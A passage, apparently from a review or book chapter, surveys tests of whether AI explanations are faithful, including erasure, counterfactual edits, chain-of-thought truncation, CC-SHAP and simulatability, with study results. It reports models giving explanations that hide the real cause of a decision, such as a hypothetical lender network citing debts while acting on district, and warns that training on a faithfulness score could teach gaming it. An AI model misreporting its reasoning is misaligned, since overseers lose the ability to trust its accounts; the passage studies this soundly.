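By these scores, the address is the real reason, although an underwriter would prefer the other highlight. The same would be true for the electrician, whose refusal was wrong. But the scores also depend on the system's confidence. If it had given the refusal a probability of only 0.55, no highlight could have a comprehensiveness score above 0.55. A lender that compares two systems by this measure may partly be comparing their confidence.

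A sentence of reasons marks no words, but a reader can treat it as a rule that applies to other applicants. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures for this. If *f* is the system's decision and *e* its explanation, they are:

consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

sufficiency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

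Consistency measures whether applicants who got the same explanation also got the same decision. Sufficiency (not the erasure measure of the same name) also includes applicants who fit that explanation but were given a different one.

Suppose 200 applicants have debts above 40 percent of their income. The network refuses the 60 who live in Northgate, giving their debts as the reason each time, and approves the other 140. Consistency is 100 percent, because everyone who received this explanation was refused. Sufficiency is only 30 percent, because only 60 of the 200 applicants with such debts were refused. An underwriter who read only the refusals would never notice the problem, because it shows up in the 140 approvals.

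The result depends on who applies. If everyone with heavy debts lived in Northgate, sufficiency would also be 100 percent, and the lender would discover the problem only when it opened a branch elsewhere. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each new setting. They also show that nobody can verify these properties from samples unless explanations recur across inputs. If a language model words every refusal differently, someone would first have to group its explanations by meaning.

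### Changing a word or a concept

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues edited the input and checked whether the explanation reflected the edit. They trained a separate network to make the edits. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava used a simpler version that inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

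An explanation that repeats the entire input will always pass this test. The test also ignores any effect that doesn't reverse the answer, so it counts a word that lowers the probability of refusal from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) instead measures how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, and correlates that shift with whether the explanation mentions the word. A generator that mentions everything then gets no credit, because its mentions don't distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't.

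Random adjectives are unlikely to matter much in a loan application. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model list the concepts in a question, such as a person's occupation or gender, and changed these one at a time to estimate each concept's causal effect on the answer. They then compared these effects with the influence that the explanations attributed to each concept. In the lender's case, the explanations would often mention the debts, which have little effect, and never the district, which has a large one, so the correlation between actual and attributed influence would be negative.

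This is probably the test closest to what the lender needs, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out two drawbacks. Changing one concept at a time can't show how concepts interact, and it can create impossible cases. When the researchers applied the method to medical records, it changed a patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but left a note that she had reached menopause at or after 40. A model's response to such a patient may have little to do with its responses to real ones.

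### Changing the reasoning or the model

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed a model's chain of thought while keeping the question the same. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, or replaced it with dots. If the answer stayed the same, the model had apparently not needed the reasoning, so they counted this as a sign of unfaithfulness. They also paraphrased the reasoning, which should not change the answer. If it did, that would suggest the model relied on the wording rather than the meaning.

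The model's ability affects these results. A capable model doesn't need to write out an easy calculation, so its answer stays the same when researchers delete the calculation. The test then counts the reasoning as unfaithful, even if it describes exactly what the model did. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks, but some of that decline may only mean that the models had less need to write out their steps. If a weak model is confused by any odd text, its answer will change often and its reasoning will seem important. Zaman and Srivastava note that a truncated explanation may be unlike anything in a model's training, so a fall in the answer's probability may partly reflect the strange input.

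Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning also leaves the same information in its weights. If the model learned a policy during training, it can apply the 40 percent limit even without the words "the limit is 40 percent" in its reasoning. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the weights to remove the content of a step and then checked whether the answer changed. If it does, the model probably relied on that content, even if it didn't need to read it in the text. But it is difficult to remove one piece of knowledge without damaging others, and a damaged model may change its answer for unrelated reasons.

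### Comparing what influences the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, a test by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), uses SHAP to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer. It then does the same for the explanation and scores how similar the two sets of contributions are. For the van buyer, "Northgate" would contribute most to the refusal, and "$1,350" would contribute most to the sentence about debts. The score would be low, although both the refusal and the sentence are correct.

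*Benchmarking Faithfulness* describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues that adds increasing amounts of noise to the input. If the answer and the explanation depend on each other, both should become unreliable at similar noise levels. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since two unconnected modules might also fail at the same noise level.

The thesis also tried to validate its own score, which compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. The test used e-UG, a system that answers questions about images. The explanation module in e-UG receives the question and the predicted answer directly, so it can write a sensible reason without using information from the answering module. Removing these direct inputs should have made the explanations more faithful. On one dataset, the score for the text input rose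 as expected, but the score for the image did not, and neither score rose on a second dataset. Without explanations of known faithfulness, it is hard to tell whether the explanations had not become more faithful or the score had failed to detect the improvement.

### Predicting the system from its explanation

Simulatability gives the explanation to an observer, who may be a person or another model. In its basic form, the observer predicts the system's answer to the same input:

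simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer has to predict the system's answer, whether or not it is correct. But an explanation that begins with "Declined because" reveals the answer, so the observer will predict it even if the rest of the sentence is nonsense.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase and colleagues (2020) checked whether an observer could predict the system's answer from the explanation alone. If so, they counted the explanation as leaking the answer. They calculated how much explanations improved the observer's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking ones, and then averaged the two figures. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten raise it by 5. The plain average is 36.5 points, and the adjusted one is 22.5. The method keeps leaking explanations, which is sensible because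 a good reason often reveals the answer. For example, "Her debts are above the limit" implies a refusal without stating it.

When simulatability is measured by how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions, a worse system could appear to have better explanations. An observer who knows the lender's policy will correctly predict nearly every decision of a system that follows it, even without an explanation. If the observer is already right 95 percent of the time, a perfect explanation can add only 5 percentage points. A system that refuses people because of their address is harder to predict, so a faithful explanation of its decisions can add much more.

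### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank objected more generally that most of these tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness to the model's inner workings. They describe their own test, CC-SHAP, as a measure of self-consistency too.

How serious this objection is depends largely on the model assumption, which says that models must reason identically if they behave identically. If that is true, enough evidence about behaviour will also reveal the reasoning. If it is false, as with the district and the postcode, testing outputs alone cannot show which reason the model used.

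The right test also depends on what the person asking needs to know. The van buyer wants to know what would have changed the decision, and she can learn that from the network's behaviour. An engineer who plans to delete the district from the network's input needs to know whether the network will get the same information from the postcode. Checking that the explanation is consistent with the network's decisions isn't enough to establish that.

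### A test of the tests

To check whether faithfulness tests work, Zaman and Srivastava changed what a model believed so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version believes that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. This resembles the earlier thought experiment, in which the system is replaced but the explanation stays the same.

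A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. *Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Since the two versions give the same answer, a difference in accuracy can't explain a difference in scores. The researchers tried seven tests on two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the diagnosticity, in percent, for three of their four tasks. Random guessing would score 50.

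| Test | Fact-checking: Qwen | Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen | Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a random word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulatability | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55.4 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 55.9 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
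| Cutting the reasoning short | 75.2 | 41.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 | 49.0 | 46.5 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 82.4 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 26.6 | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| Inserting a mistake | 49.3 | 40.5 | 57.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 55.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 51.0 | 53.5 |

Most results were close to guessing. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for fact-checking with Qwen but did much worse than guessing with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight combinations of task and model. No test beat guessing by a statistically significant margin on the multi-step questions.

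The figures near zero probably mean that the tests failed to distinguish the explanations, rather than that they scored the unfaithful ones as more faithful. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of the test with dots on a fact-checking task, its diagnosticity fell from 82.4 to 0.8 percent. This supports Siegel and colleagues' view that tests should measure changes in probability as well as changes in the answer.

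The study also depends on whether the models adopted the new beliefs. In the main experiments, the researchers put these beliefs in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. To check the edits, they measured whether a model found the supposedly faithful explanation less surprising than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for the fourth task, which used analogies between cities and countries. On that task, CC-SHAP's diagnosticity for chains of thought was 93.9 percent with Gemma and 31.8 percent with Qwen, but we can't conclude much about CC-SHAP from either figure because the edits were so unreliable. The fact-checking results are more trustworthy, and they are enough to show that a test can work on one model and fail on another.

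### A positive result for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied simulatability to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper argues that tests based on planted cues or reasoning errors become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are misled by fewer cues and make fewer errors. Its own test requires only that a model's answers vary between similar inputs.

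The researchers turned each record in seven datasets into a yes-or-no question. Most questions called for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. In one dataset, the question was which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The model under test answered a question and explained its answer, then answered a question about a similar real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids impossible combinations of features, and allowing two changes accounts for interactions between features.

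Five other language models tried to predict the second answer. They always saw the first question and its answer, so an explanation that merely repeated the answer would tell them nothing new. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers then calculated the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

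For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 percent. The largest possible gain was 28.8 points, so the NSG was about 36 percent. Dividing by the largest possible gain reduces the advantage that a hard-to-predict system would otherwise have. An NSG of 1 means that predictions were perfect with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

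All 18 models had a positive NSG. It ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. "B" in the table stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | NSG, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 11.0%; 1.7B: 15.8%; 4B: 24.2%; 8B: 29.2%; 14B: 33.9%; 32B: 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 17.5%; 4B: 36.5%; 12B: 33.7%; 27B: 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 32.8%; mini: 34.3%; GPT-5.2: 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26.8%; Sonnet: 33.8%; Opus: 28.4% |
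| Gemini 3 | Flash: 30.8%; Pro: 28.4% |

The score rises steadily with model size in the Qwen family but shows no clear trend among the proprietary models. The researchers suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little once a model is modestly capable. Letting a model reason for longer also makes little difference.

Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG, though it was right only 52.6 percent of the time on the six datasets with known answers. Qwen 3 8B was right 62.3 percent of the time but had a lower NSG. Unlike joint F1 and e-ViL's overall score, NSG separates the quality of explanations from the accuracy of predictions, since a model that predicts heart disease badly can still reveal what its predictions depend on.

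The score depends partly on the observer. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points of accuracy from the explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. The difference remains after dividing each gain by the room for improvement, with an NSG of 33 to 36 percent for the weaker predictors and about 23 percent for the stronger ones. The ranking of the 18 models was similar for all five predictors, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure. People might give different results, since in Hong and Roth's study explanations helped language models predict GPT-4's answers far more than they helped people.

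An average also hides bad cases. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. "Highly misleading" may be too strong for some of the other cases, because the definition includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

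The lender should worry most about the results for questions with a moral or social side. The average NSG was 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 percent for the self-driving car, where Gemma 3 12B scored minus 30.4 percent. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9.4 and 2.9 percent. The researchers found no general sign that models concealed the influence of protected characteristics. In the income prediction task, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. But in one income example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when the researchers varied race and marital status, though its explanation had mentioned neither.

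### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation can help an observer even if the model has no information about how it reached its decision. It might only remind the predictor that chest pain matters for heart disease, or persuade it that the model's answer will stay the same. When the answer did stay the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without explanations and in 12 to 20 percent with them.

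Psychologists have faced the same question about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson compared people's accounts of why they had acted with the guesses of observers who knew only the situation. They found that the two were often similar, and concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own thinking.

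*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a similar comparison by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The outside model can make a good guess but has no access to the first model's computation. If self-explanations were also just good guesses, the replacement should help the predictors as much as the original. The table compares the NSG for the three best models in each family, except Gemini, which had only two in the study.

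| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations from an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed on a second record, which had a longer tenure and more education. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer on that record when they read its own explanation, and were wrong when they read the other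 model's.

The advantage of a model's own explanations is real but small. Other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, leaving a difference in accuracy of about half a percentage point to a little over one point. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore available to an outsider who saw the question and the answer.

The advantage may not come from introspection either, because the same weights produce both the explanation and the answer to the second question. If a model generally associates a short tenure with leaving, it will tend to cite tenure and also to change its answer when tenure changes. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's could, even if the explanation contained no information about how the model reached this particular answer. Reasoning models can also reread their own chain of thought, although the Gemma models,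 which don't have one, showed a small advantage too.

Some researchers have tried to train self-knowledge into models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to explain themselves, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers, for example on which words of the input had influenced an output. The trained models generally described their own computations better than other models could describe them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) trained models to make choices using numerical weights that the researchers had selected, such as how much each feature of an apartment should count. The models could report these weights to some extent, and training them to do so made their reports more accurate.

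Both methods reward a model for giving explanations that match its decision process, which ordinary training on human explanations doesn't do. But the model's reports can be only as good as the answers it was trained on, and nobody has a list of correct weights for the lender's network. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests training on NSG, which wouldn't require such a list. But the model would then be trained to raise the same score used to test it, and it might learn to write whatever helps the predictors.

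### Objections to the tests

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests suit language models at all. They argue that each of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fails. The randomness and sensitivity to punctuation that complicate the hint studies also undermine the model and prediction assumptions. They say the linearity assumption fails because a model may ignore its input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still report a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expressed one.

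They add that edited inputs can cause refusals or contain patterns that a model exploits.

The objections about randomness and wording are good reasons to repeat measurements, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did so for a few models. Repeated answers from Qwen 3 32B showed that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent. The measured NSG was 35.6 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Three wordings of the prompt gave scores between 26.3 and 29.9 percent on three of the datasets. The study also used real records, which avoids most of the problems with artificial inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study but leave simulatability out of their discussion.

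Their sentiment example partly supports testing explanations by erasure. They acknowledge that if an explanation cites certain words and the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation may well be unfaithful. But the test can't show whether the model never used the words or fell back on general knowledge only once they were removed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them, as well as by faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning. Both positions make sense if they apply to different users. The underwriter needs only an argument she can check, while the van buyer needs the real reason.

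The position paper reports no experiments, but one of its suggestions is to compare people's accuracy, speed and workload when they make decisions with and without explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier warning applies here, since better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful. The results would also depend on the system's accuracy.

Suppose underwriters accept a system's answer 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and choose the opposite answer otherwise. Now suppose persuasive explanations lead them to accept every answer.

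| Accuracy of the system | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 40% | 44% | 40% |

The explanations seem very helpful with the first system and harmful with the second, although they affect the underwriters the same way in both cases. The lender could avoid this misleading result by reporting separately how often underwriters accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. With either system, both rates would rise from 80 to 100 percent, showing that the explanations made underwriters more trusting but no better at spotting mistakes.
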